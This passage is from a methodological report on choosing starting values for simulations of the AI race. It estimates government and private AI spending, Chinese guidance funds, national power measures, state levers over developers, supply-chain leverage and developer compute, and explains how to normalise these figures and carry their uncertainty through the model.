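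The leak also exposed an attempt at influence that normally stays hidden. If Congress had adopted parts of the draft without Politico publishing it, a researcher who studied only the public debate would have missed Anthropic's role. Now that the text is public, researchers can use process-tracing, looking for Anthropic's wording in later bills.

Comparing the final law with Anthropic's preferences will be harder. The draft may show what the company really wanted, or only what it thought Congress would accept. Democrats have also won both houses since October, which makes Congress far less likely to override state AI laws, according to National Law Review. If a future law leaves those state laws in place, the election may explain that better than Anthropic's rewriting or its critics' pressure.

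## Estimating the money, authority and foreign influence of governments

A government can tax and borrow, give orders to companies, and put pressure on other governments. Ghiberdic and Zoe L give the United States and China the same three resources as the developers. This keeps the program simple, but it combines a state's legal power at home and its leverage abroad into one influence score, and the two can differ widely. Taiwan's government, for example, has almost no authority over American developers, but nearly all of their chips pass through packaging plants on its territory.

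### Public budgets and emergency money

The US government spends far less on AI than American companies do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 total was $5.9 billion, with $5.1 billion in grants and $0.8 billion in contracts. Most grant money goes through the Department of Health and Human Services, so much of it probably pays for medical research. The Defense Department accounted for about three quarters of the contract spending. These figures come from public records, which leave out classified contracts, so the true military total is higher.

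The ratio of private to public money in American AI is 49 to 1 when each is measured over a single year. The survey gives a ratio of 14 to 1 because it compares $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 with the $20.4 billion of public money, which covers twelve years.

Stanford HAI finds $3.7 billion in public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 in the European countries it tracks. The US government spent $4.6 billion excluding grants, or 1.2 times as much. Including grants raises the ratio to five and a half, but only on the American side, because the European total has no grants in it. Leaving out Britain, which is no longer in the European Union and accounts for $1.6 billion of the European total, raises the ratio without grants from 1.2 to 2.2. The European figures may also be too high, because some long-term agreements record the most a government may spend rather than what it did spend.

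These contracts do not include the EU's own programmes. In February 2025, the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Private companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, so only the remaining €50 billion could be public money, which a modeller should spread over several years.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts government purchases of AI in China at $5.6 billion a year. It also cites an estimate of up to $10 billion for AI research and development in 2018. Both figures are old, but they suggest that China's direct public spending on AI is at least as high as that of the United States.

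A state in a race could spend far more than its current budget. A modeller can estimate how much more from what earlier national projects cost as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in their peak years. The same share of 2024 GDP would be $116 billion a year for the United States and about $76 billion each for China and the EU.

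| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI spending | $5.9 billion (2024) | $5.6 billion a year in purchases, up to $10 billion in research (2018) | At most $2.1 billion in national contracts (2013–2024 total) |
| Apollo-sized programme, per year | $116 billion | $76 billion | $76 billion |
| Private investment in AI companies | $285.9 billion (2025) | $12.4 billion (2025) | €150 billion pledged over several years |

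Governments can exceed the amounts in the middle row. In March 2020, for example, the US Congress passed a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief package, equal to about a tenth of GDP. Actors also differ in how quickly they can spend. EU leaders agreed on a joint recovery fund in July 2020, but its main part made no payments until August 2021. In a simulation with yearly turns, emergency money from the EU should therefore arrive one turn after leaders agree to it.

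Official comparisons with past projects are a poor guide to spending. An American executive order launched the Genesis Mission, an AI programme for science, in November 2025, and its backers compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. A modeller should set the programme's budget to the amount Congress provides.

A government also can't use emergency money to buy chips that nobody has made. A US government with $116 billion to spend would compete for hardware with five American companies that Goldman Sachs expected to spend $764 billion in 2026. Some of the government's money would push up prices, and most of the chips it got would otherwise have gone to developers. A government in a hurry might prefer to take control of existing chips, and its ability to do that depends on its legal powers rather than its budget.

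### Chinese guidance funds and the 23-to-1 gap

According to Stanford HAI, private investors put 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China in 2025. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* gives the Chinese amount as $12.4 billion. If a modeller used the 23-to-1 ratio to set national capital and started the United States at 100, China would start at about 4.

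That would be far too low, because the ratio leaves out government guidance funds. China's central and local governments set up these funds to steer money into industries they consider important. The funds don't appear in databases of private capital (The Next Web, 2026). Beraja and colleagues traced 1,863 of them, with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. In a typical fund, a government agency makes the investment decisions and keeps a veto, while state-owned companies and banks contribute part of the money. About 23 percent of the funds' investment went to AI firms.

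Stanford HAI puts the funds' investment in AI firms at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. How much this narrows the gap depends on how a modeller converts the total into a yearly flow:

| Treatment of the $184 billion | Added to China's $12.4 billion | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Nothing | 23 to 1 |
| Spread over 23 years | $8 billion | 14 to 1 |
| Spread over the last 10 years | $18 billion | 9 to 1 |
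| Added all at once | $184 billion | 1.5 to 1 |

The last row is wrong because it adds two decades of investment to a single year. Spreading the money over ten years is more realistic than spreading it over 23, since the funds multiplied after 2012. Even so, the current flow may be lower than $18 billion, because Chinese governments set up an average of 238 local funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but have averaged only 115 a year since 2019.

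The $184 billion is also a loose measure of money for leading AI. Beraja and colleagues started from 1.4 million firms that Chinese registration records identify as AI firms, very few of which will ever train a large model. Guidance funds spread their money more evenly across the country than private funds do, and they back firms with fewer software products. These firms then produced new software faster than privately funded firms, so the money was not necessarily wasted. But a dollar that supports a small firm in an inland province adds little to China's position in a race between leading developers.

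Some money may also be counted twice. About 73 percent of the guidance funds' money passes through other investment funds before it reaches a firm. If a private database records one of those funds as an ordinary investor, the $12.4 billion may already include the same money.

Public and private money are also hard to separate because government investment may attract private investment. Of the 9,623 AI firms whose funding the researchers observed, 4,115 had both government and private investors, and in the vast majority of these the government invested first. The researchers think private investors treat a government's choice of firm as a sign of official support. If so, guidance funds also influence where China's private money goes. Alternatively, governments may simply tend to invest earlier in a firm's life.

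The 23-to-1 ratio excludes what large technology companies spend on their own data centers. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that the major American companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, well above the $285.9 billion of private investment. Goldman Sachs' projections for 2026 show five American companies outspending four Chinese ones by 7.5 to 1.

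A government cannot spend private investment, and adding it to the state's capital would count it twice in a simulation where developers are separate actors. But a modeller can reasonably assign guidance funds to the Chinese state, because a government agency decides where the money goes. These funds invested about $91 billion a year across all industries in the decade to 2023. China could therefore run an Apollo-sized AI programme through existing funds if it were willing to take the money away from other industries.

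### Two measures of national resources

Some simulations need a measure of a state's overall strength, for example to decide which state gives way in a crisis. The best-known measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, an academic database on conflicts between states. The index averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

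The American political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such measures exaggerate the strength of poor countries with large populations. They count a country's resources without subtracting what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. A billion poor farmers produce a great deal in total, but they also consume most of it, which leaves little for the government to use against a rival. Beckley proposes a simple correction:

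power = GDP × GDP per person

GDP represents the size of the economy, and GDP per person represents how efficiently the country uses its resources and how much it has left over.

The two measures can rank the same countries in opposite orders. In an invented example, Magna has a billion people who produce $5,000 each, for a GDP of $5 trillion, and Parva has 100 million people who produce $40,000 each, for a GDP of $4 trillion.

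| | Magna | Parva |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| Share of urban population | 10% | 3% |
| Share of iron and steel | 8% | 3% |
| Share of energy consumption | 8% | 4% |
| Share of military personnel | 10% | 1% |
| Share of military spending | 3% | 5% |
| **Six-indicator index** | **8.6%** | **2.9%** |
| GDP × GDP per person (trillions × thousands) | 5 × 5 = **25** | 4 × 40 = **160** |

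Magna is three times as strong as Parva on the six-indicator index, but Parva is more than six times as strong as Magna on Beckley's measure.

Beckley tests his measure on long rivalries in which one country had more resources in total and the other had more left over after costs. Nineteenth-century China had a far larger population than Britain and a larger economy for much of the period, but Britain and later Japan repeatedly defeated it and forced it to give up territory. Germany beat Russia in the First World War, and the Soviet Union lost the Cold War although it produced more steel than the United States and had a larger army. In a statistical test on two centuries of great-power wars and disputes, Beckley's measure predicted outcomes better than total resources did. When he reran recently published studies with his measure in place of the original one, it fitted the data better in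 most of them.

GDP × GDP per person equals GDP squared divided by population, so gaining poor citizens can lower a country's score. If Parva took over a region of 100 million people who produced $5,000 each, its GDP would rise from $4 trillion to $4.5 trillion, but its score would fall from 160 to 101. The lower score makes sense if the new citizens cost more to govern than they contribute, but less sense if the region has the world's best chip factory.

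Squaring GDP also magnifies disagreements about how to measure it. At market exchange rates, the United States had a GDP of about $29 trillion in 2024 and China about $19 trillion. Given populations of 340 million and 1.41 billion, Beckley's formula puts the United States ahead by almost 10 to 1. Adjusting for lower Chinese prices raises China's GDP to about $38 trillion and reduces the American lead to 2.4 to 1. The six-indicator index puts China ahead of the United States. Lind (2024) takes a position between these extremes in *Back to Bipolarity*, arguing that China's rise has brought back a world with two leading powers.

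Market exchange rates suit a rule about buying Nvidia chips, which China must pay for at world prices, but prices adjusted for purchasing power are better for soldiers, construction or electricity, which China pays for at domestic prices.

Neither measure includes anything specific to AI. *AI Sovereignty* suggests measuring national power in AI by the computing capacity a country can use and by how many leading models it has in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations so far. It also suggests measuring the share of that capacity the country controls independently. By the earlier estimates for the end of 2025, Chinese companies had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including 1.8 million inside China. China's independent share is 64 percent if "independent" means inside the country, but 32 percent if it means made in China, since Chinese chips supply 904,000 H100-equivalents.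 The paper's comparison with air power supports the stricter definition, because a country that flies foreign aircraft depends on another country for new ones.

### Legal authority over developers

Governments have several ways to make a developer change what it does:

| Lever | What a government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Block the sale of chips, or of models, to chosen countries | Buyers can smuggle or find substitutes |
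| Procurement | Buy from a developer or exclude it from contracts | Most developers earn little from governments |
| Licensing | Require approval or registration before release | Officials must be able to judge the models |
| Emergency production powers | Put government orders first, or direct supplies | Courts and public opinion may resist |
| State ownership | Vote on company decisions and share in profits | Small stakes bring little control |

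The strength of these levers does not depend on how many rules a government has. In *The Big AI State*, Chen (2026) points out that the Trump administration has rolled back AI regulation while carrying out very large government projects to secure technological dominance. A score based on the number of AI laws would show the state withdrawing from the industry while it was becoming more involved.

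Share ownership is the form of government influence that has grown most visibly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the US government now owns shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, often in return for federal money that originally came without such conditions. According to the article, 2 percent of a $3 trillion AI developer would be worth $60 billion, about ten times what the government spent on AI in 2024. A stake that small would give the government few votes, and the government could not spend the $60 billion without selling its shares. Because it would profit from the developer's growth, it might also be less willing to use its other powers against the company.

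The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in early 2026 is an American example of procurement power. Segal interprets it as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. The direct cost was small, since Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.3 percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. The designation can also discourage military suppliers from using Anthropic's products, but the company's quarterly revenue still rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion between the first and third quarters. A simulation should therefore not let such a designation cripple a developer that sells mainly to businesses. The effect on other developers may be larger, because they have seen what a dispute with the Pentagon can lead to.

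In March 2025, Chinese regulators finalised rules that require clear labels on AI-generated content, and the first requirements took effect later that year. These rules apply to a whole industry, whereas the Pentagon singled out one company after an argument. Segal writes that the interests of Chinese technology companies and the state do not always overlap, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command. The labelling rules fit that description, but they are weak evidence of how far the government could go in directing a developer's chips or research, because labelling costs little and a company has much less reason to resist it than to resist losing its hardware.

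### Scoring powers that governments rarely use

Many of the strongest government powers exist in law but have never affected an AI developer. A modeller can score them better by estimating separately how much each power could affect, how likely the government is to use it in a given turn, and how likely the order is to survive a challenge in court. Scoring them by past use would give zero, and scoring them by what the law allows would give most governments almost complete control.

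Multiplying these numbers gives an expected effect, but actions with the same expected effect can have very different consequences. Suppose a government could seize 80 percent of a developer's compute, with a 4.5 percent chance of trying in any year and a 50 percent chance of winning in court. The expected loss is 1.8 percent of the developer's compute a year. A routine reporting rule that takes up 2 percent of its compute, with a 90 percent chance of being in force, causes the same expected loss. The developer would hardly notice the rule, while a seizure could force it out of the race. The simulation should therefore draw at random each turn whether the government acts, and apply the full effect when it does.

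The chance of use is hard to estimate when the record is empty. If a government has had a power for 20 years without using it, the record is still consistent with a yearly chance of up to 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, adds one imaginary use and one imaginary year without use:

yearly chance = (0 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 4.5%

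If the government has a 4.5 percent chance of using the power each year, it has about a one-in-five chance of using it at least once in a five-year game. At 14 percent a year, the chance is slightly better than even. A modeller should run the simulation with both rates. Past decades are a poor guide to simulating advanced AI, because governments had much less reason to seize a technology company's computers. The annual chance could start low and rise after events in the game, such as a major accident or a rival's breakthrough.

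Governments also gain and lose powers. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule on AI exports that would have controlled certain closed AI models as well as chips. According to Stanford HAI, the Trump administration rescinded it in May. A simulation that began in March and treated the rule as permanent would have given the United States a power that it gave up two months later.

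A government power can change developers' behaviour even if it is never used, because developers may comply in advance to avoid provoking the government. The nationalisation scenario in Ghiberdic and Zoe L's simulation leaves this out. The American takeover of compute and China's new oversight of its developers are both scheduled events that no state chooses, so developers can't lower the risk by cooperating. If players were told how likely each power is to be used, and what would make its use more likely, the threat could affect their decisions.

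### The Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity index

A government's influence abroad varies from country to country. The United States may have great influence over Japan and almost none over Myanmar, so a single number can't describe both. The University of Denver's Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity index therefore gives each pair of countries two scores, one for each country's capacity to influence the other. *China-US Competition* (Moyer, Meisel and colleagues, 2021) explains how the index works.

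Each score combines two quantities. Bandwidth is the amount of contact between the countries, and it is the same in both directions. Dependence is how much one country relies on the other, and it can be very unequal. If a small country sends half of its exports to a large neighbour, those exports may be only 1 percent of the neighbour's trade. A survey of experts provided the weights:

| Type of tie | Weight in bandwidth | Weight in dependence |
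|---|---|---|
| Economic | 49%: total trade in goods (35), trade agreements (14) | 77%: trade and aid relative to GDP (49), share of all trade and aid (28) |
| Political | 30%: shared international organisations (19), diplomats (11) | None |
| Security | 21%: alliances (13), arms transfers (8) | 23%: share of arms imports (13), arms relative to military spending (10) |

The index puts bandwidth and dependence on scales from 0 to 1, multiplies them, and rescales the product so that 1 is the strongest influence on record between any two countries. The published scores imply that the highest product before rescaling was about 0.571. For influence over Indonesia in 2020, the calculation is:

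- China: 0.462 × 0.323 ÷ 0.571 = 0.261
- United States: 0.410 × 0.341 ÷ 0.571 = 0.245

Indonesia depended slightly more on the United States, but China had more influence overall because it had more contact with Indonesia. American influence there came mainly from security ties, while China's gains in such countries have been mostly economic. A simulation could track security and economic influence separately, because a threat to stop arms sales and a threat to stop buying palm oil would worry different people in the Indonesian government.

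The index shows China catching up with the United States worldwide. The United States had more influence than China in 160 countries in 1992 and in 140 in 2020, while the number where China led rose from 33 to 61. These counts treat all countries equally, but in a simulation of AI competition, influence over the few places that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines matters more than influence over dozens of others.

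The index measures how much influence a country could exert. Pardee Institute's *Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity* says the index covers only open, official ties and leaves out covert activity and a government's willingness to use its influence. The index also does not measure whether pressure would succeed, and pressure often fails. Moyer and colleagues note that Russia largely ignored Western demands despite the cost of sanctions, partly because it had China's support, though they credit a UN ban on Iranian oil sales with helping persuade Iran to limit its nuclear programme.

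### Control of AI supply chains

For AI, the index's largest gap is the lack of a variable for chips, cloud computing or access to models. It counts trade in goods by value, although a product that makes up a small share of trade can be the hardest to replace. Suppose a country imports $500 billion of goods a year, including $5 billion of chipmaking machines that only one other country sells. The index counts those machines as 1 percent of imports, the same as $5 billion of coffee, even though the country could buy coffee elsewhere but couldn't expand its chip industry without the machines.

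Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, offer a better starting point, with a model of trade in which power comes from unequal dependence on imports. A modeller can adapt the idea to a single product:

leverage = buyer's loss if supply stops − seller's loss if sales stop

In the example, suppose that without new machines the buyer loses $40 billion a year in chip production, while the seller loses $5 billion in sales. The seller's leverage is $35 billion. For the coffee, the buyer might lose $0.5 billion while it finds new suppliers, and the seller might lose $2 billion until it finds new customers. The seller's leverage is then −$1.5 billion, so the buyer could threaten the seller. The index would give both products the same weight.

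Such dependence is common in AI. oiip's *The Great AI Game* finds chokepoints and near monopolies at every layer of the industry. It concludes that only the United States and China can realistically secure all the layers for themselves, however much other states spend. The EU could raise $76 billion a year for an emergency AI programme and still need American permission for most of the chips. EU capital should therefore count for less in a simulation than the same amount of American capital, unless the rules already model this dependence by letting suppliers refuse to sell.

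Even China and the United States depend on other countries and on each other. Huawei relies on foreign memory chips, and American companies need rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. China announced broad new controls on rare earth exports in October 2025, then suspended them for a year in November as part of a truce with Washington. This leverage helped China even though it barely used it. In December 2025, the United States and several partner countries signed the Pax Silica declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI. The declaration would not add to the influence index because it is neither a military alliance nor a trade agreement.

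How fast a cutoff works depends on what the supplier withholds. A country that loses access to new chipmaking machines can keep producing chips on its existing ones, though it will slowly fall behind. Losing access to new chips stops its compute from growing but leaves existing data centers running. Access to rented chips or foreign models can end the same day. The blog post *The AI cold war* describes such a case in 2026, when the White House cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. The post says that the apparent aim was to exclude only people who weren't American citizens, and that Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it struggled to tell users apart. This is one commentator's account and weak evidence for any numerical estimate, but it illustrates why a model's foreign users should count as a source of influence for the developer's home state as well as for the developer.

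Ghiberdic and Zoe L give each state a "supply chain robustness" score from 0 to 1, and compute costs more when the score is low. The score changes only through scheduled events, such as new tariffs, so neither state can put pressure on the other's supplies. The designers could add this leverage by letting a state lower its rival's score at some cost to its own capital, since its own companies would lose sales. The effect should also shrink with repeated use, because each cutoff gives the rival more reason to build a substitute.

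## Turning estimates into starting values

The estimates of compute, capital and influence are from different months, use different units and vary widely in uncertainty. A simulation needs one number for each resource of each actor, or a rule for drawing one at random. To produce these, a modeller sets a date, converts the units, chooses a scale, carries the uncertainty through the calculations, fills the gaps and records every judgment.

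### One date and one unit

Compute at the leading developers has been growing about fourfold a year, or 12 percent a month. If a modeller takes one developer's compute from the end of December and another's from the end of March, the three-month gap inflates the second developer's figure by about 40 percent relative to the first.

The date can also decide who starts in front. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2024 put Google DeepMind first with 420,000 H100-equivalents, ahead of OpenAI (384,000), Meta's AI division (248,000), Anthropic (209,000) and SpaceXAI (203,000). A year later, OpenAI was ahead. For a date in between, a modeller can assume steady percentage growth:

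compute = value at start of year × (value at end ÷ value at start)^(fraction of year elapsed)

For mid-2025, this gives about 817,000 for OpenAI and 815,000 for DeepMind, so a game that starts then should treat them as equal.

Steady growth is a poor assumption for a developer that adds chips in large blocks. The formula gives SpaceXAI 480,000 H100-equivalents at the end of September 2025, but the company had only about 330,000, because the first block at Colossus 2, with 278,000, didn't come online until around October. Rental deals cause similar jumps. In a simulation that starts on April 30, 2026, Colossus 1 counts toward SpaceXAI's compute, but in one that starts on June 1, it counts toward Anthropic's.

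The developers' share of the world's compute also depends on which world total is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and a later estimate for the end of 2025 was 20 million. The five developers' combined 6.15 million is 41 percent of the lower figure and 31 percent of the higher one. Most of the difference between the totals probably comes from timing, since Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 16 million by the third quarter of 2025.

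The newest figures for different resources rarely share a date. A modeller who combined Anthropic's compute from December 2025 with its cash after the November 2026 share sale would give the company money it raised eleven months after the hardware count. It is usually better to pick the date with the best evidence for the most important resource and adjust the other figures to that date.

After aligning the dates, the modeller converts compute to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and money to dollars available per turn. Influence has no natural unit, so the modeller rates it directly on a scale.

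### Four scales for the same estimates

Normalisation converts quantities with different units to a common scale, often 0 to 100. Four common methods give very different starting values from the same estimates of compute at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | Percentage of the largest | Share of the total | Logarithmic scale | Smallest 0, largest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
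| OpenAI | 1.74 | 100 | 28 | 75 | 100 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 91 | 26 | 73 | 85 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 68 | 19 | 69 | 50 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 57 | 16 | 67 | 33 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 37 | 10 | 60 | 0 |

For Anthropic, the calculations are:

- Percentage of the largest: 100 × 1.19 ÷ 1.74 = 68
- Share of the total: 100 × 1.19 ÷ 6.15 = 19
- Logarithmic scale: 100 × log(1,190,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ log(10,000,000 ÷ 10,000) = 69
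- Smallest to largest: 100 × (1.19 − 0.64) ÷ (1.74 − 0.64) = 50

The scale from smallest to largest gives SpaceXAI a compute value of zero, although it had the computing power of 640,000 H100s. If market income is influence times compute, as in the running example, SpaceXAI would earn nothing from customers however much influence it had. OpenAI would collect income every turn and could spend it on more chips, so a lead created by the scaling method would grow during the game.

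This scale also makes each developer's value depend on which other developers are in the game. If the modeller adds DeepSeek with the placeholder of 110,000 H100-equivalents, DeepSeek gets the value of 0. SpaceXAI then rises from 0 to 33 and Anthropic from 50 to 66, although neither has gained any chips.

Percentages of the largest and shares of the total both preserve the ratios between developers. If OpenAI and SpaceXAI have equal influence, OpenAI earns 2.7 times as much as SpaceXAI on either scale, matching the ratio of their compute. On the logarithmic scale it earns only 1.2 times as much, so that scale suits the income rule badly. It works better for a rule in which every doubling of compute has the same effect, for example on research progress. Each doubling adds 10 points on this scale, so an action that adds 10 points would give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI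 only 0.64 million.

A logarithmic scale also needs two arbitrary end points. The table uses 10,000 H100-equivalents for 0 and 10 million for 100. Raising the lower end point to 100,000 would reduce OpenAI's score from 75 to 62 and SpaceXAI's from 60 to 40.

The choice of scale affects how much compute counts in the final score, even if its weight stays the same. The running example gives normalised compute a weight of 0.34. The difference in compute between OpenAI and SpaceXAI is worth 21 points when compute is expressed as a percentage of the largest value, 6 as a share of the total, 5 on the logarithmic scale and 34 on the scale from smallest to largest.

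A ceiling of 100 also causes problems when a resource grows this fast. Three years of fourfold annual growth would multiply OpenAI's compute by 64. To leave room for that, a linear scale would have to start OpenAI below 2 and every other developer lower still. The safest design keeps compute in H100-equivalents, without a ceiling, in every rule for buying, renting or using chips. The program can then convert it to a percentage of the largest holding each turn, only for the score.

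### Drawing starting values from ranges

A single starting value hides the modeller's uncertainty. Monte Carlo simulation instead runs the game many times, drawing new values for the uncertain quantities each time. RAND uses this method in a model of two economies competing over AGI.

For a quantity that cannot fall below zero and could be off by a large factor, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale is a reasonable choice:

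draw = median × e^(σz), where σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

Here z is a random number from a standard bell curve, and 3.29 is the width of a 90% interval in standard deviations. For DeepMind, whose interval is 1.01 to 2.55 million H100-equivalents, σ is 0.28, so z = 1 gives 2.1 million and z = −1 gives 1.2 million.

The formula fits OpenAI less well because OpenAI's interval stretches proportionally further down than up, reflecting the small chance that its 1.9 GW refers to whole facilities. Epoch AI publishes the code for its models, so a modeller can use the simulated values directly and keep this asymmetry.

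The program should draw each starting value once and keep it for the whole run. Redrawing every turn would make chips appear and vanish for no reason. If the program scales the draws, it should divide them all by the same number in every run. Scaling each set so that its largest value is 100 would give the leader the same score in every run and hide the uncertainty about how much compute it has.

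Errors that several actors share need a single draw. One example is the installation lag, which affects the estimates for both DeepMind and Meta. With a lag of half a quarter, about 88 percent of Google's chips and 91 percent of Meta's were running at the end of 2025. With a lag of two quarters, the figures are 55 and 62 percent. Holding everything else at its median gives these results, in millions of H100-equivalents:

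| Installation lag | DeepMind | Meta's AI division | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter for both | 2.02 | 1.18 | 1.7 |
| Two quarters for both | 1.26 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| Half a quarter for Google, two for Meta | 2.02 | 0.84 | 2.4 |
| Two quarters for Google, half for Meta | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.1 |

If the lag is the same for both companies, DeepMind always has at least one and a half times as much compute. If each company's lag is drawn independently, the last two rows are also possible, and DeepMind is either far ahead or almost level. Races depend mostly on ratios between rivals, so independent draws would make the outcome look less certain than the evidence warrants.

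Lags are partly correlated across companies. A fault in a new chip generation delays everyone, but one company may install servers faster than another. A modeller can draw a common lag and then add a smaller random difference for each company. Epoch AI does something similar in its DeepMind estimate, drawing DeepMind's shares of Google's cloud and internal compute with a correlation of 50 percent.

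Overestimating one developer's compute can mean underestimating another's. If Anthropic rents more of SpaceX's chips than the modeller thinks, SpaceXAI has fewer than the modeller thinks. Sampling the size of the rental once, then adding it to Anthropic and subtracting it from SpaceXAI, keeps their combined total right.

Games with language models as players cost too much to run thousands of times. A modeller who can afford only 30 runs per scenario can draw 30 sets of starting values and use the same 30 for every scenario. A difference between the tariff and nationalisation scenarios, for example, then can't come from different starting values.

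### Filling gaps

Missing values should not be entered as zero, especially where the rules multiply resources, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Most missing values can be estimated as a range from related evidence, and the range should be wider when that evidence is weaker.

One option is to borrow a value from another year and widen the range. Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business covers 2025 but not 2024. Epoch AI therefore used its 2025 estimate of DeepMind's share for 2024 and widened the interval from 32–67 percent to 25–75 percent, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess".

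Company accounts can also limit the range of an unknown quantity. SpaceX's filing combines the cost of renting cloud computers with other infrastructure, so it doesn't show how many chips SpaceXAI rented. Epoch AI estimated from increases in several cost lines that rental spending was plausibly $1 to $2 billion in 2025, enough for roughly 57,000 to 114,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each. It settled on a range of 30,000 to 120,000. That range spans only 14 percent of SpaceXAI's total compute, so narrowing it would hardly change a game.

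DeepSeek's placeholder, by contrast, could plausibly be wrong by a factor of five either way, so DeepSeek could have anywhere from 22,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. This 25-fold range carries over directly to its market income. An afternoon of research on DeepSeek would therefore improve the starting values more than a week on SpaceXAI's rentals.

If a figure is missing for most actors, as cash is for the developers, inventing it for each one is hard to defend. It may be better to replace it with the same proxy for all actors.

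### A record of every judgment

Two modellers can start from the same documents and end up with different games because they made different small choices. A short record for each starting value lets others find those choices and change them:

| Entry | Google DeepMind's compute |
|---|---|
| Date | December 31, 2025 |
| Estimate and 90% interval | 1.58 million H100-equivalents (1.01–2.55 million) |
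| Source and version | Epoch AI's methodology page, September 2026 |
| Main judgment | DeepMind used 46 percent of Google's running chips |
| Errors shared with others | Installation lag, with Meta |
| Scale | Percentage of the largest: 91 |
| What would change it | A statement from Google about DeepMind's share |

The version matters because estimates change. For example, Epoch AI's launch announcement and methodology page give different figures for SpaceXAI. A modeller who noted only "Epoch AI, 2026" couldn't tell later which figure the game used.

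### How three published exercises set their values

Ghiberdic and Zoe L set their starting values using published figures, user counts, Hugging Face data and language models. They prompted a model for the four "values" and adjusted some of its answers by hand. The numbers are in a configuration file and the prompts in a text file, so other researchers can substitute their own. But the write-up doesn't list the numbers, the dates they refer to or any ranges, so readers can't tell which numbers are based on data and which on a model's answers.

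The write-up gives the limit on the two states' combined compute as "5,000 H200 equivalents", without indicating whether the program counts in single chips or in thousands. Because an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, the limit is easy to compare with real totals:

| Reading of the 5,000 limit | H100-equivalents | Comparison with the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single chips | 5,000 | 0.025 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide |
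| Thousands of chips | 5 million | A quarter of the 20 million, and less than the five American developers used |

Neither reading fits the real world. Under the first, DeepSeek's placeholder alone is 22 times the limit. Under the second, the United States would start the simulation far over the limit, since American companies owned at least 14.8 million.

To fit the whole world's compute under the limit of 5,000, each unit would have to stand for at least 4,000 H100-equivalents, and that would leave no room for growth. If the world's total tripled every year, it would reach 540 million H100-equivalents after a three-year game, and each unit would have to stand for 108,000. OpenAI would then start with 16 units, DeepMind with 15, Anthropic with 11 and DeepSeek with 1. A modeller who enters real chip counts therefore also has to change the limit.

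**Intelligence Rising** is a tabletop exercise that uses no real units. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In the first structured version, four teams (two states and two technology companies) each had an abstract budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. These scores helped determine whether a team's actions succeeded, and the actions changed the scores. Compute had no score of its own, although players regularly tried to accumulate chips, researchers and data.

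Players could attempt almost anything, such as having a state nationalise a company, so the facilitator had to decide on the spot what happened. This makes precise starting values less important, because a facilitator would notice if a leading developer had no compute, whereas a program would keep running. But outcomes then depend largely on the facilitator's own beliefs about who is powerful, which are harder to inspect than a program's starting values. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators resolved some actions differently and filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

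*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes very rapid AI progress up to the end of 2027. It is a story rather than a game, but it also needs starting values, and Dean (2025) explains in *Compute Forecast* how he estimated each one. OpenAI's reported costs implied that it rented an average of about 250,000 H100s during 2024. Because its fleet was growing, Dean raised this to 460,000 for the end of the year. He placed Anthropic a little lower because its lower revenue and smaller user base gave it less access to money. For Google and Meta, he assumed that 30 percent of each company's compute went to developing AGI.

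The unit is slightly different from Epoch AI's, since Dean rates chips by total processing performance, but both methods count a GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. The estimates for the end of 2024 are therefore comparable:

| Developer | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Epoch's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 536,000 | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 |
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 |
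| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 |
| Meta's AI division | 332,000 | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 200,000 | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 |

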